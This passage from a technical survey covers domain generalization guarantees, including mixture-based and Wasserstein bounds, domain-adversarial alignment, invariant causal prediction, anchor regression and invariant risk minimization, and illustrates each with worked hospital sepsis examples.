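Mohri, Sivek and Suresh reached this objective through a practical problem, which they describe in *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019). In federated learning, many phones or hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, and the mix of later users may differ from the mix in training. Their learner minimizes its error on the worst mixture in a chosen set. If a model has errors of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 at three hospitals, its error on the worst mixture is 0.10. If no hospital will supply more than half of the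 future patients, that error falls to 0.07.

A large neural network may fit every training record. Its training error is then zero on every source, so training with the min-max objective cannot reduce it further. The guarantee for mixtures still holds, but only when it is stated with the true source errors rather than the training errors.

### Why a new hospital is seldom a mixture

The mixture assumption is reasonable when the domains are groups of people whose proportions may change, such as age groups or speakers of different languages. It is less reasonable for a new hospital, because every patient there would have to look like a random patient from one of the source hospitals, with that hospital's analyser and coding habits. The assumption fails if the new hospital uses even one device that no source hospital has.

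Mixtures are a narrow set of targets, even without new equipment. Suppose patients at one source have an average age of 50 and an average lactate of 2.0, while patients at another have an average age of 60 and an average lactate of 2.4. A mixture of the two with an average age of 55 must have an average lactate of 2.2. With three sources, two weights determine the whole mixture, but a real hospital can differ from the sources in dozens of measurements independently.

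*Moment Alignment* (2025) bases an error bound on the mixture assumption, which it supports by noting that a mixture of enough bell curves can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result depends on choosing the bell curves freely, and the source distributions, such as those of three existing hospitals, are already fixed.

Unlabelled records from the rural hospital can refute the mixture assumption, for example if the hospital's average lactate is clearly higher than that of every source. But they cannot confirm it, because a mixture must also match the hospital's diagnoses, which these records do not include.

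Some hospitals lie outside the mixtures but in a direction in which the sources already differ. Suppose that two hospitals differ only in how common sepsis is, at 10% and 20%, and that a third has a rate of 25%. One can write the third as a combination of the first two with weights $-0.5$ and $1.5$. A model that misses 30% of cases and raises no false alarms has errors of 0.03 and 0.06 at the first two, and the same weights give its error at the third, 0.075. If the weights of $k$ sources must add up to 1 but may be as low as $-a$, the worst error is

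$$(1 + ka)\max_i \text{err}_{D_i}(h) - a\sum_i \text{err}_{D_i}(h).$$

A model with the same error at every source therefore has that error on all these extrapolated domains too.

This expression can be difficult to minimize. Because it subtracts source errors, it can have many local minima even when the loss on each source is convex. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2022), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed the problem as a game against an adversary who keeps presenting new test domains. They proved that extrapolation is computationally much harder than handling mixtures, although it requires a similar amount of data. They also found that empirical risk minimization, or a noisy version of it, has the best possible worst-case performance on both tasks. These results cover only combinations of the sources, so they do not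 apply to the new analyser.

### Targets near a mixture

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, extend the guarantee to targets that are merely close to a mixture. Their bound has the form

$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) \leq \sum_i \pi_i\, \text{err}_{D_i}(h) + \gamma + d_{\max} + \rho.$$

The weights $\pi_i$ define the mixture of sources closest to the target, and $\gamma$ is the divergence between that mixture and the target. The term $d_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between any two sources, and $\rho$ measures how much the labelling rules of the mixture and the target differ.

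Unlabelled source records are enough to estimate $d_{\max}$, at least from below. The weights in the weighted sum of source errors aren't known in advance, but the largest source error can replace the sum. Estimating $\gamma$, however, requires inputs from the target, as *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) also points out, and estimating $\rho$ requires labels.

The bound also requires the labelling rules to belong to the hypothesis class. Without this condition, the odd and even lactate readings give a counterexample. Suppose patients have sepsis exactly when the last digit of their reading is even. Then every term in the bound is close to zero for the rule that never alerts, yet this rule is wrong about every rural patient.

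The term $d_{\max}$ is often unnecessary. If the target is a mixture of the sources and one labelling rule holds everywhere, Albuquerque and colleagues bound the target error by the weighted source error plus $d_{\max}$, but linearity gives the same bound without $d_{\max}$. The term helps only when the average source error is known for one fixed set of weights and the error at each source is not. Developers can measure each source error separately, so $d_{\max}$ is a weak justification for training methods that try to make the sources look alike.

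Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, prove a version with fixed weights and replace the mixtures with a larger set, which contains every distribution whose divergence from each source is at most $d_{\max}$. If lactate readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2 at one hospital and from 2 to 4 at another, the larger set includes the even spread from 1 to 3, which is not a mixture of the two. However, these two sources have a divergence of 1, so the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

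### Rare domains close to common ones

Deng and colleagues assume a meta-distribution but obtain a guarantee for every domain in it, however rare. Their cover condition is that each domain lies within a divergence $\delta$ of some common domain, meaning one with probability at least $p$. If there are enough sources, each common domain makes up at least a share $p/2$ of them. A model with average error $\beta$ over the sources then has an error of at most $2\beta/p$ on each common domain, and on any domain at all

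$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) \leq \frac{2\beta}{p} + \delta,$$

leaving out the allowance for a limited number of patients. With $p = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.25, and about 200 sources are enough for 95% confidence that every common domain has its share.

Checking each source separately gives a much better result. If no source has an error above 0.02, the bound becomes 0.07. Each common domain then has to appear only once among the sources, and 51 sources are enough for that.

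The proof requires $\delta$ to compare labelled patients, not just their measurements. Otherwise, a hospital with identical measurements but reversed diagnoses would count as a perfect match. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) similarly extends the mixture argument from inputs to input-label pairs. Source data cannot confirm the cover condition, because the condition concerns domains that may be too rare to appear among the sources.

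### Distances that count how far readings move

The divergence depends on how many patients fall in each region, not on how far their readings have moved. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the move into account. If a new analyser reads up to 0.2 too high, the distance is at most 0.2, even if every reading changes. If a model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its expected losses on two domains differ by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between them. So if its expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ on every source, it is at most $\varepsilon + Lr$ on every target within Wasserstein distance $r$ of a mixture of the sources. Distributionally robust optimization can also use a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around a mixture as its set of possible targets.

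A tiny change in a reading near the cut-off can switch the alert on or off, so the probability of a wrong label can change abruptly. One solution is a loss that is 1 for every wrong label and falls steadily to 0 as a reading moves a distance $m$ past the cut-off on the correct side, which gives $L = 1/m$. With $m = 1$, an average loss of 0.05 at the source and $r = 0.2$, the error with the new analyser is at most 0.25. If the analyser is the only difference between the hospitals, $r$ could come from the manufacturer's specification, without any rural data.

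Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, use the same argument to prove that

$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) \leq \sum_i \pi_i\, \text{err}_{D_i}(h) + L\,W(D', D_\pi),$$

where $D_\pi$ is the mixture with weights $\pi_i$ and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the network's internal features on the two domains. They then replace each source error with an upper bound, found by treating that source as a target and comparing it with the other sources. The full bound has these parts:

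| Term | What it measures | What is needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the other sources | Average loss where the model has labels | Labelled source data |
| Label-frequency term | Differences in how common each class is, weighted by the loss on that class | Labelled source data |
| Alignment loss | How far a source's features lie from the average features of the same class in other sources | Labelled source data |
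| Scatter | How widely features spread around those averages | Labelled source data |
| Diameter $R$ | The largest distance between any two points in feature space | The network's design |
| $W(D', D_\pi)$ | The distance from the target to the mixture | Labelled target data |

The full version is a worse guarantee than the short one, because the hospitals can measure their own errors directly. Its limit on the distance between two distributions is also true whatever the network has learned, since the limit is $R$ plus two non-negative terms, and no two distributions in a space of diameter $R$ can be more than $R$ apart. The limit therefore gives no reason to expect that lowering the alignment loss will bring the domains closer.

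The alignment loss may still be useful in practice. On VLCS, a benchmark that combines four collections of photographs, Yeom and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a target's alignment loss and the gap between target and source error. Computing this loss requires target labels. Their full training method reached an average accuracy of 73.0% on four image benchmarks, compared with 68.9% for pooled ERM and 67.6% for group distributionally robust optimization. The last figure is no surprise, since group distributionally robust optimization is designed for targets that are mixtures of the sources, and a target made up of sketches, for example, is not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons.

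In *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, Phung, Le and colleagues split the target loss in a similar way but use a different distance. They consider the two terms that involve the target almost impossible to reduce when the target is unknown.

### Inferring variation across targets from variation across sources

Instead of assuming a number for the distance to the target, one can assume that the differences among the sources limit the differences among all domains. This is the approach of Ye and colleagues in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They define the variation $V(\phi, \mathcal{E})$ of a feature $\phi$ as the largest difference between its distributions in any two domains of a set $\mathcal{E}$, among cases with the same label. An expansion function $s$ is an increasing function with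 $s(x) \geq x$ and $s(0) = 0$ that approaches 0 as $x$ does. The assumption is that

$$V(\phi, \text{all domains}) \leq s\big(V(\phi, \text{sources})\big)$$

for every feature that distinguishes the labels well enough. Suppose that $s(x) = 3x$ and that lactate readings among patients with the same diagnosis have a variation of 0.02 across the sources. Their variation across all hospitals is then at most 0.06. From such an assumption, Ye and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the generalization error on unseen domains. *HYPO* (2024) uses these results to justify training a network to keep the variation within each class low.

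Because $s(0) = 0$, a feature that is perfectly stable across the sources must be perfectly stable everywhere. In the analyser example, if $g$ is right about every patient, the output of $g'$ is perfectly stable across the sources but means the opposite at the rural hospital. No expansion function is consistent with this, so the assumption holds only if the set of features excludes rules like $g'$.

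Source data can cast doubt on a proposed $s$. If a feature's variation is 0.02 across two hospitals and 0.10 across three, $s(x) = 3x$ looks too optimistic. But the next hospital may not fit the proposed function even if many held-out hospitals do.

### How making the sources look alike can backfire

In domain-adversarial training, one network learns a representation of each patient, and a second, the domain classifier, is trained to predict from it which hospital the patient came from. The first network is trained to predict the diagnosis while making the hospital as hard as possible to predict. The hope is that a model whose representation doesn't distinguish the source hospitals will also work at a new one.

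Suppose that a lactate rule correctly identifies which patients have sepsis at every hospital, and that 10% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B have it. The rule's alerts are three times as common at B, so they carry information about the hospital. Any predictor based on a perfectly aligned representation must raise alerts at the same rate at both hospitals, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 0.2.

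The opponent cannot use a ward code to distinguish the hospitals if the code marks 20% of patients at each. At A it marks all the septic patients and an equal number of healthy ones, and at B it marks two thirds of the septic patients and no healthy ones. A model that alerts whenever it sees the code is wrong about 10% of patients at each hospital, which is the lowest total error that perfect alignment allows. If 20% of rural patients are septic and the code marks another 20%, all healthy, the model is wrong about 40% of rural patients, whereas the lactate rule would make no mistakes.

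Unlabelled rural records would not reveal the problem, because the code is equally common at all three hospitals. In the domain adaptation bound, computed on the representation with A as the source, the divergence is zero and the source error is 0.1. But alignment has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3, because the best remaining predictor never alerts and has errors of 0.1 at A and 0.2 at the rural hospital. The bound is therefore 0.4, which equals the model's error.

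Discarding information in this way can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. Sicilia and colleagues discuss earlier results of this kind, including one showing that alignment can increase the target error when label frequencies differ a lot between domains. They also note that alignment shrinks $d_{\max}$ and therefore the set of distributions their bound covers, so the target may end up further outside that set. Phung and colleagues describe a trade-off between aligning the sources, which makes it easier to estimate the loss accurately from limited data, and training a representation only to predict well, which spreads the sources out and may be more likely to cover a new target.

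Alignment does not always do harm. On PACS, the method of Albuquerque and colleagues averaged 73.6% accuracy on unseen styles, compared with 71.6% for pooled ERM, and it usually also brought the unseen style closer to the sources. But the researchers used accuracy on the unseen style to decide when to stop training. In a separate comparison, the method averaged 73.5% with this stopping rule, 68.8% when they used source loss instead, and 65.6% when they used source accuracy.

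In the ward-code example, aligning the representations separately for septic and healthy patients would help. The lactate rule is aligned in this sense because it gives the same answer for all septic patients at both hospitals, and likewise for all healthy ones. The ward code is not, since it marks every septic patient at A but only two thirds of them at B. This comparison needs only labelled source data, but it cannot show that lactate will indicate sepsis in the same way at a third hospital.

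## Relations between inputs and labels that stay the same in every domain

A learner can look for a relation between inputs and labels that stays the same in every hospital, instead of making the hospitals look alike. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but the strength of that link varies and may be much weaker in a third country, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Pooled ERM merges the two sets of pictures, so it loses the information needed to distinguish these links.

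A relation between some features and the label is invariant if the conditional distribution of the label given those features is the same in every domain. A feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes from domain to domain.

### A linear example

Suppose the label is a number $Y$, the severity of a patient's sepsis. $X_1$ is the amount of bacteria in the blood, which makes sepsis worse, and $X_2$ is the amount of fluid that doctors give in response. Each is a difference from its usual value, so it can be negative. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, with hospital names added, the variables arise as follows:

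$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

Only $\sigma^2$ differs between the source hospitals. Both measurements are informative about $Y$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ for bacteria and 1 for fluid. The best linear predictor weights them in inverse proportion to their noise variance, which gives $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for bacteria and $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ for fluid. These weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at a hospital with $\sigma^2 = 1$, and 0.2 and 0.8 at one with $\sigma^2 = 4$. Pooled ERM on equal numbers of patients from these two hospitals gives 0.29 and 0.71.

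A third hospital, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, gives every patient 10 extra units of fluid. This raises the pooled predictor's estimate of each patient's severity by about 7.1, and its expected squared error is 52.5, compared with 1 for the rule $\hat Y = X_1$. Min-max ERM does even worse than pooled ERM, with an error of 65.6. Every linear predictor has its larger error at the source with $\sigma^2 = 4$, so min-max ERM uses the weights that are best for that source, 0.2 and 0.8.

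Comparing the two source hospitals would have shown that fluid is unreliable. Regression on bacteria alone gives a weight of 1 at both hospitals, while regression on fluid alone gives 0.67 at one and 0.89 at the other. If the way bacteria and fluid arise can change arbitrarily at a new hospital, and the noise in $Y$ stays bounded, then $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only linear rule with finite worst-case error.

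However, this protection increases error at the two sources, where the invariant rule has errors of 1 and 4, compared with 0.59 and 0.84 for the pooled predictor. If every hospital in the country follows the same guideline on fluids, ignoring fluids reduces accuracy with no benefit.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. The hypothesis for a set $S$ of measurements is that one linear regression of $Y$ on $S$ holds at every source, with the same weights and the same distribution of residuals (the part of $Y$ that the regression leaves unexplained). A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then compares the mean and variance of the residuals at each source with those at the other sources. It rejects $S$ if the differences are statistically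 significant at level $\alpha$. The method, called invariant causal prediction, tests every possible set and returns the measurements that appear in every set it does not reject.

The method assumes that the hypothesis is true for some set $S^*$. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ (the variables with an arrow into $Y$ in a causal diagram) form such a set, provided that nothing that differs between hospitals acts on $Y$ itself. Peters and colleagues prove that the output $\hat S$ then satisfies

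$$\Pr[\hat S \subseteq S^*] \geq 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because the test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the measurements common to all accepted sets must lie inside $S^*$. The method may run thousands of tests, but it needs no correction for their number, because the proof relies only on the test of $S^*$.

This assumption fails in the fluid example because the residuals of the regression on bacteria have variance 1 at one hospital and 4 at the other. With enough data, the test therefore rejects every set, including the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues count this against the method, but the hospitals can at least learn from the rejections that the assumption is false.

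### When the output is safe on a new domain

The theorem limits false inclusions but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions at a new hospital. Suppose severity is $Y = X_1 + X_3 + \text{noise}$, where $X_1$ is the patient's bacteria level and $X_3$ is the patient's frailty. Frailty has the same distribution at every source and is unrelated to bacteria, while the spread of bacteria levels differs between sources. The test accepts $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$, so the output is their intersection, $\{X_1\}$, which contains no false cause. But at a rural hospital whose patients are 10 units frailer on average, a predictor that uses only bacteria is 10 units too low on average. Peters and colleagues note that an incomplete set of causes need not be invariant.

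The output is safe if it includes every direct cause and $Y$ depends on those causes in the same way at the new hospital. For linear models with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables, Peters and colleagues give conditions under which all the causes can be identified from unlimited data. One is that the sources include an undisturbed domain and, for each measurement, another domain in which only that measurement is disturbed, so 20 measurements require 21 domains. Two domains are enough if, in the second, the noise in all the measurements is disturbed at once by independent random amounts, which is closer to how hospitals differ. For some causal structures, disturbing the right variable alone is enough.

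The method also offers more cautious protection when the hospitals are fewer or more similar. Peters and colleagues attach a confidence region to the regression weights of each accepted set, and show that the union of these regions contains the invariant weights with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. A rural hospital could therefore compare the predictions of every accepted regression. In the frailty example, these would differ by about 10 units for a typical rural patient, which is a clear warning. If they all agreed, the hospital would have good reason to trust them, as long as the relation holds there, which the hospital cannot confirm from source data.

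With few patients, the test accepts many sets that have little in common, so the output is often empty. The method is also designed to return an empty output when there is only one source domain.

The search is also slow, because 20 measurements have about a million subsets and 100 have about $10^{30}$. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that deciding whether any nontrivial invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even for linear models with two domains. A fast method for all cases would therefore also solve many other problems that seem intractable. The obstacle is computing time, so data from more patients does not remove it. However, the result concerns the worst case. If doctors are willing to assume that at most three of 100 measurements are direct causes, only 166,751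 subsets remain, and a computer can test them all.

### Protection against shifts of limited size

Invariant predictors guard against arbitrarily large changes, but a new hospital may differ only moderately from the source hospitals. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) lets the user choose how large a shift to guard against. The anchor is a variable that affects the others but is not affected by them, such as the hospital a patient comes from.

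One of their examples has a hidden variable. Suppose two equally large hospitals have average readings one unit above and one unit below the overall mean, so that $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A patient's frailty $H$, which nobody records, raises both the reading and the severity:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The predictor is $bX$. Its residual $Y - bX$ has two parts: the hospital's average residual, and the patient's deviation from that average. Anchor regression minimizes the mean square of the deviations plus $\gamma$ times the mean square of the hospital averages, which in this case is

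$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma\,(1-b)^2.$$

Ordinary least squares is the case $\gamma = 1$. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes residuals that differ between hospitals. As $\gamma$ grows, $b$ approaches 1, the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$.

If a new hospital's readings average $t$ units from the overall mean, the expected squared error there is the same expression with $t^2$ in place of $\gamma$. Minimizing it with $\gamma = 5$ therefore gives the lowest possible worst-case error over all shifts of up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ units. The three choices compare as follows:

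| Choice of $\gamma$ | Weight $b$ | Error with no shift | Error with a shift of 2.24 | Error with a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Unlimited (causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal weight becomes the best of the three only when the shift exceeds about 3.5 units.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with any number of measurements and hidden variables. For every linear predictor, the penalized error on the sources equals the worst-case error over shifts that are in the directions in which the sources differ and are at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times as strong as the shifts among the sources. The hospital may influence $Y$ directly, which invariant causal prediction does not allow. But everything except the shifts, including the distribution of the noise, must be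 the same at the new hospital.

The restriction on directions matters a great deal when there are few sources. The averages of three hospitals can differ in at most two directions, and no choice of $\gamma$ protects against a shift in a third. In the example, the two sources differ only in $X$. If a new hospital's patients are $t$ units frailer, the causal weight adds $4t^2$ to the error and least squares adds about $1.8t^2$, so the causal weight is worse for every $t$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same in a similar example.

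Given the linear model, labelled source data are enough to compute the worst-case error for any $\gamma$. Unlabelled rural records can show how far the average reading has moved, but not why. If the average is 2 units higher, the predictor with $\gamma = 5$ has an error of 4.3 when the cause is a shift in the readings themselves, and 15.8 when the cause is frailer patients.

### Invariant risk minimization

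Both methods need measurements that could sensibly be causes. The pixels of an X-ray image are not, although the condition of the lungs behind them may be. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn a representation $\Phi$ of the input together with a predictor $w$ that acts on it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a single $w$ to be the best possible one at every source:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_i R_{D_i}(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_{D_i}(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ for every } i,$$

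where $R_D$ is the expected loss on domain $D$. With squared loss, this means that the average label given the representation, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$, is the same at all sources wherever their representations overlap. The noise may differ, so the bacteria rule qualifies in the fluid example.

Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the objective very hard to minimize for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

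$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_i \left[ R_{D_i}(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_{D_i}(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative is zero if a hospital could not reduce its loss by scaling all predictions up or down. For the pooled predictor in the fluid example, it is $+0.61$ at the hospital with $\sigma^2 = 1$, where smaller predictions would be better, and $-0.61$ at the other hospital, where larger ones would be. These derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, but their squares add up. Among linear predictors, only $\hat Y = X_1$ and the useless $\hat Y = 0$ have zero penalty at both hospitals, and the first has the lower loss. With a large enough $\lambda$, the method therefore finds nearly the right answer from two domains.

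Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for a linear representation of rank $r$ on $d$ measurements, invariance across the source domains extends to all domains in their model if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied sources. This threshold rises with the number of measurements. With $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, the theorem requires more than 100 sources, such as hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations but could not.

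### Too few domains for the number of spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the input is a mixture of invariant and spurious features. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ in every domain. The $d_s$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in every direction, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ depend on the domain $i$. The learner has unlimited data from each source.

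When the mixture is linear, IRM's guarantee depends on having more than $d_s$ sources. With that many, every nontrivial solution that meets IRM's constraint uses only the invariant features, except in degenerate cases. With $d_s$ or fewer sources whose means $\mu_i$ are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features also meets the constraint and has lower error on the sources than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over that predictor.

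An example with two hospitals and two spurious features shows why. All features have variance 1, and a single invariant feature has mean $y$. The spurious features have means $(3,1)y$ at the first hospital and $(1,3)y$ at the second. Each changes a lot between hospitals, but their sum has mean $4y$ at both, so it looks invariant. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature has an error of 15.9%, and adding the sum reduces this to 0.13%. At a third hospital, where the spurious features have means $(-2,-2)y$, the sum has mean $-4y$ and the same classifier's error is 99%.

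If there were a third source with means $(1,1)y$, no weighted combination of the two spurious features would be equally informative in all three sources. In general, each new source rules out one such combination. Medical images may have thousands of spurious features, so ruling out every combination would take far more hospitals than usual.

Nonlinear representations can fail even when the number of sources is larger than $d_s$. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when the spurious features are close to values typical of some source, and behaves like pooled ERM otherwise. With 100 spurious features, one version matches the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million source patients, so its penalty is tiny. But at a hospital whose spurious features are far from those of every source, it matches pooled ERM on nearly all patients. If the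 spurious correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, its error can exceed 97%.

The number of patients needed to detect the difference in training grows exponentially with $d_s$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove similar results for several variants of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in error between the sources. They do not prove that gradient descent would find such a predictor, but nothing in IRM's objective prevents it. Preventing it would require sources that cover nearly all the values that spurious features can take, and pooled ERM or min-max ERM would then probably do as well.

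### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictors

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show that the practical penalty can fail even with only one spurious feature in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). Suppose a laboratory test is wrong for 10% of patients at every hospital, while a nurse's note is wrong for 20% at one source hospital and 25% at another. Labels and inputs are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error. The ideal invariant predictor is 0.8 times the test result, with a loss of 0.18 at every hospital.

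With a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 selects a different predictor, which outputs 0.96 in the direction of the test result if the note agrees and 0.29 if it does not. At a new hospital where 90% of the notes are wrong, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for pooled ERM. IRMv1 was designed to ignore the note, but here it relies on the note more than pooled ERM does. All three predictors still have the same sign as the test, so each gives the wrong diagnosis for 10% of patients at every hospital. They differ only in confidence, which matters if doctors read the output as a probability.

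Adding more sources does not fix this. The derivative in the penalty is linear in the note's error rate, so if a predictor's derivative is zero at two error rates, its penalty is zero at every error rate. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, four have zero penalty, but only the ideal one and the constant 0 are truly invariant. IRMv1 chooses whichever of the four has the lowest loss at the sources, and adding any number of hospitals with error rates below 28% does not change its choice. The full IRM objective would choose correctly here, because it allows $w$ to be any function and not just a scaling factor.

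Minimizing even the full IRM objective can give a poor predictor when several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct domains with a parameter $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ in which two features each have an invariant relation to the label. One predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the other has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the source domains, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss rises to almost 0.50 in some unseen domains. Its error varies even though the relation between feature and label is invariant, because the feature's own distribution changes between domains.

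Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance at the sources extends to unseen domains. Suppose that a single number $\theta$ determines a hospital's distribution and that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probabilities merely change continuously with $\theta$, even sources at every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1/4 may not be enough, because a relation can stay fixed up to 1/4 and start to change just beyond it. This cannot happen if the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, as polynomials are, because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Almost any two sources are then enough to identify all the relations that are invariant in IRM's sense. But finite data fit analytic functions and merely smooth ones equally well, so data from the sources can't confirm that the probabilities are analytic.

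Sampling error also makes almost every relation differ at least slightly between two hospitals, so strict invariance rules out almost all of them. When Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by changing the error rates at three sources by at most 0.005 each, the strict version of the scaling test accepted only the constant 0. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such differences, but nobody knows a principled way to choose it from source data.

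### Guarantees with fewer domains

Stronger assumptions about how the spurious features vary can reduce the number of sources needed. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues but finds the invariant features directly. Among patients with sepsis, the average input differs between two hospitals only because of the spurious features, so each difference between averages gives one spurious direction. With $d_s + 1$ hospitals in general position, the differences give all the spurious directions, and the learner removes them before training. In the example with means $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, two hospitals give only the direction $(2,-2)$, which leaves $(1,1)$, the same sum that caused IRM's error.

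The first algorithm needs no fewer domains than IRM, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimization. A second algorithm compares the spread of the inputs and needs only two hospitals. If the spurious features have variance 1 at one hospital and 4 at the other, the variance among patients with the same label differs by 3 in every spurious direction and stays the same in the invariant ones. Two hospitals are enough only because the algorithm assumes that all spurious features at a hospital have the same variance and that this variance differs between the two. It would mistake a spurious feature with equal variance at both hospitals for an invariant one, even if the feature's mean were reversed.

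*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows more varied spurious features. The covariance of these features at each hospital is the sum of a part that can be almost anything, even chosen by an adversary, and a random part that is independent across hospitals. The algorithm divides the source hospitals into groups. In each round, it takes a new group and keeps the largest set of directions in which patients with the same label have the same covariance at every hospital in the group.

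Matching many directions at once is hard. In each hospital, $q$ directions have about $q^2$ covariances to match, but there are only about $q\,d_s$ adjustable numbers in total, so on the order of $d_s/q$ hospitals rule out any $q$ spurious directions. A few hospitals are therefore enough to eliminate half of the spurious directions. The next group eliminates half of the remainder, and about ten rounds eliminate 1,000 spurious directions. Using new hospitals in each round matters because spurious directions that happen to match in one group are very unlikely to match in the next.

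| Method | Assumption about the spurious features | Source domains needed |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear case | Equal variance in all directions at each source | More than $d_s$ |
| Subspace recovery from averages | The same | $d_s + 1$ |
| Subspace recovery from variances | The same, and the variance differs between sources | 2 |
| Iterative feature matching | Covariance with an independent random part at each source | Order $\log d_s$, leaving out smaller factors |

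Chen and colleagues show that the older methods can still fail under their assumption. With $d_s$ sources or fewer, a combination of spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint. For pooled ERM, they give cases in which any linear classifier above a certain accuracy at every source is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means are reversed. They also mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains under their assumption, but they consider it too dependent on the exact model to be useful, so a guarantee with very few domains may depend more on the model than on the algorithm.

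All the results in the table assume a linear mixture of Gaussian features and unlimited data from each source. Iterative feature matching also requires the number of invariant features to be known in advance. The last three methods require the invariant features to have the same distribution given the label in every domain. In the fluid example, the spread of bacteria among equally ill patients differs between hospitals, so matching distributions would discard the one measurement with an invariant relation to severity. Someone who already suspects that bacteria matter can detect this mismatch in labelled source data.

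### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) study which conditions a single predictor must meet to be optimal on every domain, seen or unseen, and which conditions would guarantee this. They assume that causal features determine the probability of each label in the same way in every domain, that this probability can be determined from the input, and that the source domains together contain every possible value of the causal features.

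This requirement is stricter than the one for a universal predictor, which only needs an error below some level. It also excludes the fluid example, where the best weights differ between hospitals and no single predictor is optimal at both. The framework suits problems where spurious features, such as the background in a clear picture of a cow, add no information once the causal features are known.

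Two conditions are necessary. The predictor must be optimal at every source, and its representation must keep all the information about the causal features. Vuong and colleagues prove that if the representation loses some of this information, no predictor built on it can succeed, and that if it loses none, some predictor can. For a guarantee, the predictor must be optimal at every source and also meet at least one of three further conditions:

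| Further condition | What source data can show |
|---|---|
| The representation keeps the causal features and nothing else that varies | Differences between the observed sources can refute it |
| The sources contain every combination of causal and spurious features | Which combinations have appeared, but not which others are possible |
| The predictor remains optimal after every change to the input that leaves the causal features intact | Whether it survives the changes that someone thought to test |

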